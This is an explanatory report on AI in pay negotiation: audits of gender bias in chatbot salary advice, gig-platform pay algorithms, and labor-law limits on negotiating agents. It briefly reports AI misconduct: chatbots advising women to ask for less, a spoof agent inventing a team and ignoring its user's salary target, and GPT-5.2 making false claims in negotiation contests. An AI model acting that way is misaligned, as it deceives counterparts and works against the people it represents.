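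The tool collected wages from workers who chose to share them. It showed everyone a likely range for each firm, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the wages its employees had reported. Workers who shared their own wage also saw the median for the whole market. Firms could also look up the range and use it as their benchmark.

Workers whose only pay information was their own wage got roughly a fifth of the surplus in the riskier market and two fifths in the safer one, or about $74,000 and $78,000 in the running example. Wages were significantly higher when workers had the tool, pay ranges posted by the firms, or both. The tool worked mainly by getting workers to make requests. In the riskier market, workers with the tool did so in at least 70% of rounds, compared with at most 28% for workers without it. Wages in that market were highest when workers had both the tool and posted ranges.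 In the safer market, the tool, the ranges, and the combination raised wages by about the same amount.

Kamp and colleagues didn't vary workers' bargaining power directly. The closest thing to it in their model is the risk of losing a job by asking for more pay. They also ran a second experiment with two groups of workers. The advantaged group started on higher pay and kept experimenting for longer, like people who can search more widely for jobs. The table converts the average pay gap between the groups in the riskier market into dollars of the surplus in the running example.

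| Pay information | Gap if 25% of workers are advantaged | Gap if 50% are | Gap if 75% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $292 | $116 |
| Posted ranges | $32 | $74 | $106 |
| Tool | $116 | $558 | $1,192 |
| Posted ranges and tool | $114 | $390 | $712 |

In the safer market, no average gap exceeded $170. The tool therefore favored people who were already ahead most strongly when asking was dangerous and disadvantaged workers were a minority. The disadvantaged workers asked less often, and firms accepted a smaller share of their requests. They were still better off than with no information, when both groups earned little.

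The model probably makes raises too easy to get. It penalizes a firm by the full value of a worker for each request it refuses, so firms learn to accept high requests, whereas a real employer could often hire someone else. Workers also can't make counteroffers or play one firm off against another. The model's comparison between kinds of information is more believable than the wages it predicts, and it favors posted ranges. Workers without posted ranges did not earn significantly more than workers with them in any of the eight market conditions. Ontario has required employers with 25 or more staff to post expected pay in public job ads since January 2026. By June, 71% of ads there included pay information, according to Indeed data reported in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026).

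### What chatbots tell men and women to ask for

Unlike the simulated tool, which showed every worker the same range for a firm, a chatbot tailors its answer to the person asking. Several audits have tested how details that shouldn't matter affect that answer. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. The prompts asked what opening salary to propose for a recent graduate joining Google as a program manager, sometimes from the graduate's side and sometimes from the hiring manager's.

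When the prompt came from the graduate, GPT-4 suggested an average of $1,324 more for "he" than for "she," and GPT-4o suggested $809 more. When it came from the hiring manager, neither model showed a clear difference. The version of ChatGPT affected the advice much more than gender did. People who used ChatGPT without registering got GPT-3.5, which told graduates to ask for far less than GPT-4o did.

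*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from different companies. The prompts began with a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant" and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between people who differed only in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, 111 showed a significant difference in the suggested salary. The researchers then combined the traits that had drawn the highest salaries into one persona, a male Asian expatriate, and those that had drawn the lowest into another, a female Hispanic refugee. The models suggested a significantly higher salary for the expatriate in 35 of 40 comparisons. Few users would list all these traits in one question, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations may already have this information.

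The most recent audit, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), also covered terms other than pay. It ran 86,000 queries in two studies. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, modeled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The requests varied only in the user's stated gender, age and occupation. Men got salary recommendations that were $2,408 higher on average.

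The second study sent 20,000 queries to each of four models and signaled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. The difference was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The difference averaged $5,820 across models, but Born and colleagues put little weight on that figure because the models differed so much. Individual answers also varied a lot, so a given woman could easily have received a higher figure than a given man.

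The models also gave men and women different advice about what to bargain for. In the open-ended study, 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave came in advice to women, while 61% of mentions of stock options and 89% of mentions of client engagement came in advice to men. When the second study asked the models to rank 25 terms, they ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options, relocation help and even salary increases higher for men. No prompt had mentioned children or preferences. When 500 American adults rated how well each term fits a traditional breadwinner or caregiver, their ratings closely matched the models' pattern, with a correlation of −0.71. The advice could hurt men too, since a father who wants parental leave may not hear that he can ask for it.

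One defense of the models is that women may value flexibility more on average, so the advice could be accurate for the typical user. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their preferences is still discrimination. They also cite research by Jalal in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once the long-term cost in pay was clear. The defense is even weaker for the salary target, because a woman who values flexibility doesn't benefit from asking for less money for the same job.

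The audit measured gaps in recommended targets, not in pay, because it didn't test whether people follow the advice. It also used only stereotypically white names and American jobs. But a user would have trouble noticing the problem, because each answer looks reasonable by itself and a woman doesn't see what the chatbot would have told a man with the same résumé.

### The candidate whose agent asked for $60,000

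In the comic video from October 2026, a candidate's agent asks for about $60,000 although the employer's range starts at $85,000. The video shows several ways an agent can lose value at once. *Job Candidate Sends His Own AI Agent to an Interview With an AI Recruiter* (Dorn, 2026) calls it a spoof, so it is best read as an illustration.

According to Scoop Upworthy, a job candidate named Graham wanted $140,000 to $150,000 for a marketing manager's job. His AI agent, Victor, asked for $25,000 less than the bottom of the employer's range. Victor also said Graham managed a team that didn't exist, and Graham had to interrupt to correct it. He then restated his salary target and left the two agents to settle the details. The agents ignored the target, booked a follow-up interview and spent nearly a minute saying goodbye to each other. Graham withdrew his application.

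A stronger model might not have invented the team, but a better setup would have been enough to prevent the salary mistake. A few lines of code could have blocked any figure below the employer's published minimum. Given a short briefing on what Graham wanted, a competent agent would have warned him that his target was at least $45,000 above the top of the range. He could then have decided whether the interview was worth having.

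An agent like Victor could still do well on the usual measures if it reached agreement every time, a point *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) makes about tests of negotiating agents in general. Under American agency law, human agents must be loyal, stay within their authority and keep the principal's confidences. Tests that count agreements and surplus don't measure whether an agent meets these duties.

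### Old pay, guessed priorities and predictable requests

Advice that draws on past pay can carry old inequalities forward. Suppose a company has paid men $80,000 and women $76,000 for the same work, and a tool advises each applicant to ask for 5% more than similar people earn. Men ask for $84,000 and women for $79,800, so the gap grows from $4,000 to $4,200. Pay data may not fully explain the differences in the audits, and Born and colleagues couldn't tell whether those differences came from the models' original training text, later training or something else. A worker can reduce the risk by asking what the job pays without describing themselves, though this is harder with a chatbot that has a memory. A tool that shows everyone the employer's full pay range avoids the problem better.

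The audits suggest that a tool that knows little about its user guesses from stereotypes. This could do more damage if an agent negotiates for the user. A woman can ignore a suggestion to prioritize childcare, but an agent acting on the same assumption might give up $3,000 in salary for a benefit she would never use. The agents in Anthropic's book market often misjudged their principals' tastes in the same way. A worker's agent should therefore ask what each term is worth to the worker before making any trades.

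Popular tools also make workers easier to predict. Suppose a chatbot tells most applicants for the $90,000 job to ask for $85,000 and accept anything above $76,000. An employer can learn both figures by posing as an applicant, then refuse $85,000 and offer $76,500. The employer in Geiger and colleagues' audit could also ask the same model what to offer first. If both sides followed its advice, they would start a median of $7,500 to $25,000 apart, depending on the model version. If they then split the difference, one AI company's model would have strongly influenced the wage.

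None of the audits tested whether employers do this, and it would be less reliable than it sounds because a chatbot's answers change with the question's wording and the model version. Being predictable can even help workers. If the chatbot told everyone to refuse less than $82,000 and most applicants did, an employer that knew this would have to pay $82,000 or leave the job empty. Schelling made this point about commitment, and unions get their strength in roughly the same way. But a union can back its demand with a strike, and a chatbot has no way to stop an applicant who needs the money from accepting $76,500.

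### The case for cheap help

Even mediocre help could be worth a good deal to someone who would otherwise take the first offer. Suppose an employer offers $75,000 and a chatbot persuades the worker to ask for $80,000. Asking would gain this worker $2,350 on average, using the success rates in the Pew survey and counting a partial success as half the requested raise. The worker in the running example lost about the same amount when only the employer upgraded to the stronger model in Liang and Xu's contests. The survey probably overstates the benefit of asking, but the estimate still suggests that having some help may matter as much as having the best help.

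Biased advice can pass the same test. If a chatbot tells a woman to ask for $80,000 and an otherwise identical man to ask for $82,408, both may earn more than the $75,000 they would have accepted, but he would gain more. The simulated tool similarly raised wages while widening the gap between groups.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps inexperienced negotiators catch up. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants prepared for a negotiation either by reading the case alone or with one of three AI interfaces. Those with AI identified more of what mattered in the case. Among people who worked alone, the more experienced prepared better, but with AI, experience no longer predicted how well people prepared. The study didn't specifically recruit professional negotiators, so it can't show that a beginner with a chatbot matches an expert. Two interfaces that structured the preparation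 also worked better than open-ended chat, which suggests a cheap tool could improve without a stronger model.

Better preparation doesn't necessarily raise pay, and AI isn't always the best way to prepare. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT and a written handbook among 267 people. The handbook did best on ease of use and on how empowered people felt. In interviews, participants said the AI's guidance was fragmented and often wordy, while they could review the handbook at their own pace. But the AI coach, which let people rehearse with a simulated boss, reduced fear the most. This could matter for the many workers who never ask for more because they feel uncomfortable. Workers could use a handbook to learn and a chatbot to practice at almost no cost.

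People who have access to AI don't always use it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with AI advisers, coaches and delegates in group bargaining, 28% to 38% of the people who were offered AI help never used it to make a proposal. If those who decline already bargain least, free tools could leave them further behind other workers.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that delegating to agents creates a new source of inequality, because contests between people become contests between their agents. Workers who had no representative before could gain and still lose to an employer with a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies. One is a basic agent for everyone, which governments, unions or even employers might fund. It would help most where workers now bargain alone, but it wouldn't tell them how much the employer was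 willing to pay. The other is credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. That might work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but a job applicant who refused to deal with the employer's stronger agent would usually lose the chance at the job.

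## Pay algorithms already in use

On ride-hailing and delivery apps, workers rarely negotiate their pay. Software uses data to set a price for each job, and the worker can only accept or refuse it. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. They add that companies now manage cleaners, translators, and health and care workers this way, as well as drivers and couriers.

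Algorithmic wage setting of this kind is an extreme case of the capability gap because the worker can't make a counteroffer. Unlike the experiments, it also provides a record of what real workers earned when the company had the better software.

### How repeated offers can replace negotiation

Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip that a driver would do for £11. The software offers the driver £15, then £12 for the next similar trip, and the driver accepts both. It then tries £9 and £10.50, and the driver refuses both. From these four responses, the software can infer that the driver's minimum is between £10.50 and £12, although the driver has never named a figure. It can then offer £12 each time, leaving the company £8 of every £20 fare. With records from thousands of drivers, it could also make a good first guess at a new driver's minimum.

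The Bayesian agent in the chip-trading experiment learned from refusals in much the same way. A platform is better placed to do this than most employers because it can make dozens of offers a day to the same person, while an employer usually makes a job applicant one or two. The platform also loses little from a refusal if another driver nearby will take the trip.

A driver could try to mislead the software by refusing every offer below £14, but only if refusing did him little harm. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress (the UK's federation of unions), describes an Uber driver who has about six seconds to decide on each offer and risks getting fewer if he turns down too many. Another driver told Sharp that he takes nearly every job because "if I won't accept it, someone else will."

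Sharp argues that platforms set pay by "continually probing what rates workers will accept." This fits what the drivers describe, but platforms don't publish their methods, so outsiders have to infer them from the resulting pay.

### Uber drivers' pay before and after 2023

Uber's UK fares used to depend on the time and distance of a trip, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

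Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the effect on drivers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, worked for two years with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. UK law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and 258 drivers volunteered their records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers can't see in the app what a passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking, so the researchers worked out Uber's share by matching fares to payments made at about the same time.

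The pay figures in the table compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' spending on fuel, insurance and maintenance. The other two rows compare Uber's old fixed share of fares with its share since the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
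| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. Together, the two measures imply that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% afterwards. By that estimate, longer waits caused roughly four fifths of the 14% fall, and lower pay for time spent on jobs caused the rest.

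The remedy depends on what caused the fall in pay. If the main problem was low offers, a minimum rate per trip might solve it. But Uber pays drivers only from the moment they accept a job, so it can add drivers at almost no cost, which spreads the available trips among more people. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that time spent logged in and available is working time. Paying for that time would give Uber a reason to limit the number of idle drivers.

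Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell by £1.45, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although that drop was £3.14. The discrepancy may arise because only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

The drivers who gained did not clearly differ from the others in experience or hours worked, but they accepted a slightly higher share of the trips they were offered. This difference may not have caused the gain, but it does not support the idea that a single driver can raise their pay by holding out for better offers.

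Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its distance and the time of day. Models trained on earlier years poorly predicted pay for trips after the change, so drivers' sense of which trips paid well probably became less useful too. Models trained on newer trips predicted well, which suggests that pay followed new patterns that drivers could gradually learn.

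### Uber's reply and the limits of the audit

Uber had already disputed press reports that its share could reach 47%. A spokesman said such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The audit partly supports this, since the mean share stayed at 25%. Sharp's summary mentions the higher median but omits the mean.

Uber's mean share per trip can stay stable while the company keeps a larger share of the total passengers pay, because the mean gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. The audit found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, and that drivers earned less per minute on them.

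The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, and UK prices rose sharply between the two periods, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

Uber also calculates its share differently from the audit, by subtracting discounts for passengers and charges such as London's congestion fee. If a trip has a full price of £20, the passenger gets £4 off, and the driver receives £14, the audit would count £6 as Uber's share, while Uber would count £2. The researchers argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth and that the discount was Uber's choice. Their measure is better for judging how much of a trip's value reaches the driver, but Uber's better reflects how much money the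 company has left.

The records came from Uber's own systems, so the audit is strong evidence of what happened to these 258 drivers, though weaker evidence about the UK's roughly 100,000 others. Drivers who sign up with a workers' rights group may be unusually dissatisfied. That alone would not distort a comparison of the same people before and after, but Uber supplied the data between October 2023 and December 2024, when drivers already knew whether their pay had fallen. Those who had lost money had more reason to volunteer. On the other hand, drivers who lost so much that they quit may be missing.

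A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers in the study complained that a recruitment drive had brought in too many competitors. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. The exception is the varying share, which could not have occurred under a fixed commission. A better test would compare cities that switched at different times, but Uber has not announced the exact dates.

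### Pay that follows demand and pay that follows the person

The legal scholar Veena Dubal, who spent several years studying ride-hailing drivers as they organized, named the wider practice "algorithmic wage discrimination." *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal 2023) defines it as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and detailed data on location, behavior, supply and demand. The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because a driver who gets worse trips earns less even if the rate per mile is the same for everyone.

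Dubal compares the practice to price discrimination, in which a firm charges each customer as much as it thinks they will pay. The equivalent for wages is paying each worker as little as they will accept. Dubal says only that companies can "perhaps" do this, but objects to the practice even where they don't, because workers can't tell how the company calculated their pay and the uncertainty makes work feel like gambling. In one of Dubal's examples, the small firms that deliver parcels for Amazon rely on bonuses tied to automated scores. Cameras in the vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and this cost them bonuses.

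Dubal's definition covers both pay that varies with demand and pay that varies by worker, which have different effects. Suppose it starts to rain and an app raises the pay for a trip across town from £10 to £14 for every driver nearby. The higher rate attracts drivers when passengers need them. Now suppose the app offers £14 to one driver and £11 to another for the same trip, because the second has accepted low offers before. If the second driver would have taken the trip at either rate, the lower offer just moves £3 from the driver to the company, much as near-perfect predictions of reservation wages moved money to the employer without creating jobs.

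The boundary isn't always clear. An app might offer a driver less for a trip that ends near their home because they are likely to want it. This uses personal data to lower the driver's pay, but it may also allow a cheap trip that no other driver would take.

There is good evidence that pay varies between people doing similar work, but much less evidence that companies pay some workers less because those workers would accept less. WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one of them got slightly better offers. They could only guess why. A convincing test would need to compare offers to many pairs of drivers for exactly the same trips. The Oxford audit found growing inequality between drivers but did not run such a test, so differences in where and when they worked could explain some of that inequality.

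Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver," based on drivers' preferences and behavior. This shows that Uber intended to personalize offers, which could mean finding the least each driver will accept, the trips each driver likes, or both.

An algorithm can also lower a worker's income through the jobs it assigns. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software unlawfully gave riders less access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Striking could therefore reduce a rider's later income even if their pay rate stayed the same.

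### The case for flexible pay

A single fixed rate works badly when demand changes. If a football match ends and 100 people want rides from 60 drivers, a higher rate gives other drivers a reason to come. With the same rate all day, passengers might wait an hour after the match while drivers sit idle that afternoon. Platforms argue that adjusting pay matches drivers and passengers quickly and rewards drivers for being where people need them. They also promote drivers' freedom to choose their hours, which many ordinary jobs don't offer.

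The audit didn't measure how long passengers waited, so it can't show whether matching became faster. Longer waits for drivers probably mean shorter waits for passengers, since more cars are available. But if the service improves this way, the improvement depends on drivers spending more time waiting unpaid.

Drivers also have less freedom to choose their hours than it seems. One of Sharp's interviewees can log in whenever he likes, but he only makes money when people travel. He compares himself to a restaurant owner who could open at night but has to open when customers want food. Sharp argues against dynamic pay and draws on 11 workers, so the report can't show how many drivers would give up flexibility for a fixed rate.

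These arguments justify raising pay when demand is high much better than they justify basing pay on workers' personal data. When a football match ends, a platform can attract more drivers by offering higher pay, without knowing which drivers are short of money. A law could therefore restrict the use of personal data in setting pay and still allow higher rates at busy times.

### Colorado's vetoed ban

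In the United States, companies may generally personalize pay as long as they obey minimum wage and antidiscrimination laws, according to Dubal's account in Fordham Law News. Colorado's legislature tried to change this in 2026 with HB26-1210. The Senate passed the bill on May 6 by 19 votes to 15, and the House repassed it the next day by 41 to 23. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2, according to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), and it never became law.

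The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* would have banned the use of "surveillance data" to set an individual's wage or a consumer's price. The bill defined this as data about people's personal characteristics, online behavior (including financial circumstances) or biometrics that a company obtained by observing them or making inferences about them. The ban would have applied if the software's analysis was more than an incidental factor in the offer. It would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and "wage" included bonuses and any assignment of tasks that directly affected earnings.

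An employer could still have paid people differently based on their seniority or the tasks they were hired to do, including how well they did them. To use this exception, it would have had to explain in plain language, before hiring, what data the software considered and how. Any company using such software would also have had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, answering workers' questions about how it set their pay, and letting them challenge errors. The state's attorney general could have made rules and enforced the law as part of consumer protection.

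The ban would probably have covered negotiating agents too. In the running example, an employer might infer from a candidate's debts that they would accept $71,000, and have its agent offer that amount. The inference would be surveillance data, and the offer would depend on it. An employer could still have lawfully paid an existing employee more for bringing in new clients if it had made the required disclosures.

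The bill was less clear about whether pay could change with demand. It expressly allowed consumer prices to change with supply and demand but had no matching exception for wages. In *Colorado HB26-1210*, a note for clients of the law firm Buchalter, Kilgarriff (2026) read the bill as allowing pay to vary unless the variation relied on surveillance data. On that reading, a higher rate for every driver on a rainy night would have been lawful, but a rate that depended on each driver's distance from the passenger would have been harder to classify because it uses data about an individual's location.

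Polis objected in his veto letter that the bill was too broad, because it would capture "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). The first complaint doesn't match the bill's text, which excluded incidental factors. EPIC, a privacy group that had testified for the bill, answered the second complaint in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), saying that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. Polis had anticipated this reply, writing that he found "little comfort" in the state defining which discounts were acceptable, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

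These objections mostly concern shoppers, but a similar one applies to pay. Suppose software detects that an employee has been looking at job ads and recommends a $5,000 raise to keep them. The bill would probably have banned this raise because it depends on neither seniority nor performance, even though it benefits the employee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) that the bill could cover common and beneficial pay tools. A narrower law could forbid using personal data to lower an offer, but a company could then make everyone a low initial offer and use the same data to decide who gets a raise.

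Javier Mabrey, one of the bill's sponsors, said its supporters would be back next session, according to Common Dreams. Classifying gig workers as employees would not solve the same problem. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that US employers could still personalize any pay above the low minimum wage, and that the law has exceptions for waiting time.

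### Europe's disclosure rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, relies more on disclosure than on a ban. It covers software that helps make decisions about workers, including decisions about the price of each job. Platforms must tell workers which main factors the software considers, how much weight each has, and how a worker's data or behavior affects the result. They must do so by the first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. Workers can also ask for an explanation of a particular decision and discuss it with a person with the authority to deal with it.

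Some uses of data are forbidden outright. A platform may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they aren't working or offering to work, predict whether they will join a union or strike, or infer their health or migration status. These bans don't explicitly include data on which offers a worker has accepted, so a platform could apparently still use that history to make lower offers if it disclosed this.

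The directive also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status can entitle them to a minimum wage and paid leave. But the rules apply only to digital labor platforms, so they wouldn't cover an ordinary company that used an agent to negotiate salaries. The directive also doesn't protect the drivers in the Oxford audit, because the UK has left the EU.

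EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's research. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the rules, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

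Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by December 1. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to present one before the deadline. Unions warned that some countries planned to use the change to weaken existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for being late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a different directive. Until a country passes its own law, most of the new rights are hard to use there, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

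Even where the rules apply, a driver who learns that accepting offers lowers later ones must still decide alone whether to refuse the next. Drivers who refused together could raise the minimum the software offers. But Sharp argues that dynamic pay also undermines collective bargaining, because it leaves no wage rate to negotiate. A union would instead have to bargain over the formula, or over a minimum that applies whatever the formula produces, and it would need the platform's data to work out what drivers would earn under either.

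## Union contract talks and grievances

The evidence on AI in union bargaining consists of case reports, legal rulings and descriptions of tools. None of it measures whether an employer with AI gets a better contract from a union without AI, so any effect on pay can only be inferred. The law is better documented. Unlike a job applicant, an American union has a right to relevant information and a right to have the employer consider its arguments, and both rights limit what the employer can gain from a better agent.

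### What each side brings to contract talks

Morgan Lewis describes several tools for management. An employer with forty union contracts can have software compare them and list the differences. If thirty-five let managers order overtime with a day's notice and five require three days, the employer's negotiators know which clause to try to change and can cite the other contracts in support. Software can also compare a proposal with public contracts from the same industry, draft clauses from a bank of language the employer prefers, and keep a record of every proposal, information request and message.

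The firm considers this kind of contract analysis among the most practical and defensible uses of AI in labor relations. It sees more legal risk in scanning employees' messages for signs of low morale, because workers who feel watched may avoid union activity that the law protects. It gives no figures on whether any of these tools improve results.

Software with access to payroll data can also calculate the cost of each demand. Suppose a union represents 2,000 full-time workers who earn $30 an hour, and it asks for an extra week of vacation for the 400 with at least 20 years of service. That would cost $480,000 a year, as much as a raise of about 11.5 cents an hour for everyone. The union could do the same calculation with a free chatbot or on paper, but only if it knew how many workers qualified.

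Unions have some resources of their own. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, report that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and several national unions run joint programs with AI companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI to teach members about the technology. The UC Berkeley Labor Center publishes a long list of contract clauses on technological change. An ordinary chatbot can read these clauses as easily as an employer's system can read the employer's contracts. A national union could build one good tool and share it with all its local branches.

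A large membership helps a union in ways that don't depend on software. Thousands of members know how the work is done, which shifts are short of staff, and what they would strike over. They can also strike, which costs the employer the same however good its AI agent is.

But strike power has limits, as the recent talks at Kaiser Permanente show. Kaiser is a health care provider and insurer with more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. The Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser offered raises of 21.5% over four years in October, and the unions accepted that figure by March. The later strike therefore didn't increase the basic pay offer, though the threat of strikes may have raised the October offer.

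AI could also weaken strikes without being used in the talks. In the running example, the employer would pay up to $90,000 per job to avoid a strike. If software could do enough of the strikers' work to lower that limit to $80,000, an even split of the surplus would give a wage of $75,000 instead of $80,000. A publisher could probably replace strikers' work with software more easily than a hospital could. For some unions, this loss could be larger than any loss from facing a better negotiating agent.

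### Honest claims and the right to information

An employer or union that negotiated through software would still have a duty to bargain in good faith. The main cases on this duty are more than fifty years old, so applying them to agents involves some guesswork, but they deal with problems agents would also raise.

The leading case on honesty in bargaining is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956). A union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business, and it refused to show any records to support this. The Court upheld the NLRB's finding of bad faith. It reasoned that if a claim of inability to pay is important enough to make, it is important enough to require some proof, and that an employer that "mechanically repeats" such a claim without trying to support it could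 reasonably be found to lack good faith. But the Court didn't give unions an automatic right to see a company's financial records, because each case depends on its facts.

An agent could easily get an employer into trouble under this rule, since GPT-5.2 often made false claims in the contests that Zhu, Cui and colleagues ran. If an employer's agent falsely claimed that the company couldn't afford a raise, the union could ask for proof, and the employer would have none. A careful employer would have its agent say that the company doesn't want to pay more, since *Truitt* concerned a claim that the company couldn't pay more. The union would then find it harder to justify a demand for the company's accounts, but the agent would lose one of its more persuasive arguments. The duty of honesty applies to a union's agent too.

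Employers must also supply information that a union needs to represent its members. In a 1967 case involving Acme Industrial, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this duty to grievances. Workers had noticed machinery leaving their plant, and the contract restricted the company's right to move work elsewhere. The union filed 11 grievances and asked where the machines had gone, but the company refused to answer. The Court sided with the union, holding that the information only had to be probably relevant. Without it, the union might have paid for a full arbitration only to learn that the machines had been scrapped.

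This right partly closes the data gap between the two sides. The union in the vacation example could ask how many workers have 20 years of service and then calculate the cost itself. If an employer's agent cited its analysis to argue that a demand was too expensive, the union would have good grounds to ask for the underlying figures. It would probably have a weaker claim to the employer's private forecast of how long union members could afford to strike, especially if the employer never mentioned the forecast in the talks.

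A right to information is less useful if the information arrives late. In May 2026, the NLRB ruled against a Puerto Rico maintenance company that had refused to give a union data on wages, schedules and benefits and had delayed data on raises, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). An employer whose software can cost a proposal in minutes can't easily argue that it needs months to find the payroll figures.

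### An agent that makes one offer and never moves

An employer's agent could work out the best offer the company is willing to make, present it on the first day and never change it. General Electric tried something close to this without AI after a damaging strike in 1946, using a method that became known as Boulwareism after its vice president, Lemuel Boulware. The company asked local managers what workers wanted, researched the cost, and drew up a complete set of proposals, which it advertised to employees as a "fair, firm offer." GE would correct the offer if it had overlooked a fact, but not simply because the union disagreed. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a law review article from the period, noted that the method seemed able to reach the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently.

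In 1960, GE used this method with a union that represented about 70,000 of its employees. When the union asked what a maternity benefit would cost, a GE negotiator replied, "We talk level of benefits, not costs." When it asked how many workers would have benefited from one of GE's proposals, the answer was "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." Just before the contract expired, the union suggested moving some of the money already on offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. GE's chief negotiator said the company "would look ridiculous to change it at this late date." The union went on strike for three weeks and then accepted GE's terms.

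In *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the NLRB's finding that GE had bargained in bad faith, even though the talks had produced a contract. The court objected to GE's combination of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining and firmness so heavily publicized that the company could no longer change its own position. It did not ban making the best offer first or require GE to haggle or concede anything. Judge Friendly agreed that GE had unlawfully withheld cost data and dealt separately with local branches of the union, but he disagreed with the objection to GE's combined tactics because he thought the majority was policing bargaining styles that Congress had left to the parties.

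Under this ruling, an agent could lawfully open with its best offer, but whether it has bargained depends on how it responds afterwards. Suppose it offers a package worth $4 million a year, and the union asks to move $500,000 of that from wages to pensions. If the agent finds that the change would actually cost the company $700,000, explains why and provides the figures, it has bargained even though it refuses. If it is programmed to reject every package except its own, it has repeated GE's mistake. Programming it that way is much the same as ordering a human negotiator not to budge. The Second Circuit saw no difference between an employer who gives that order and leaves on a long vacation and one who stays and repeats it every day.

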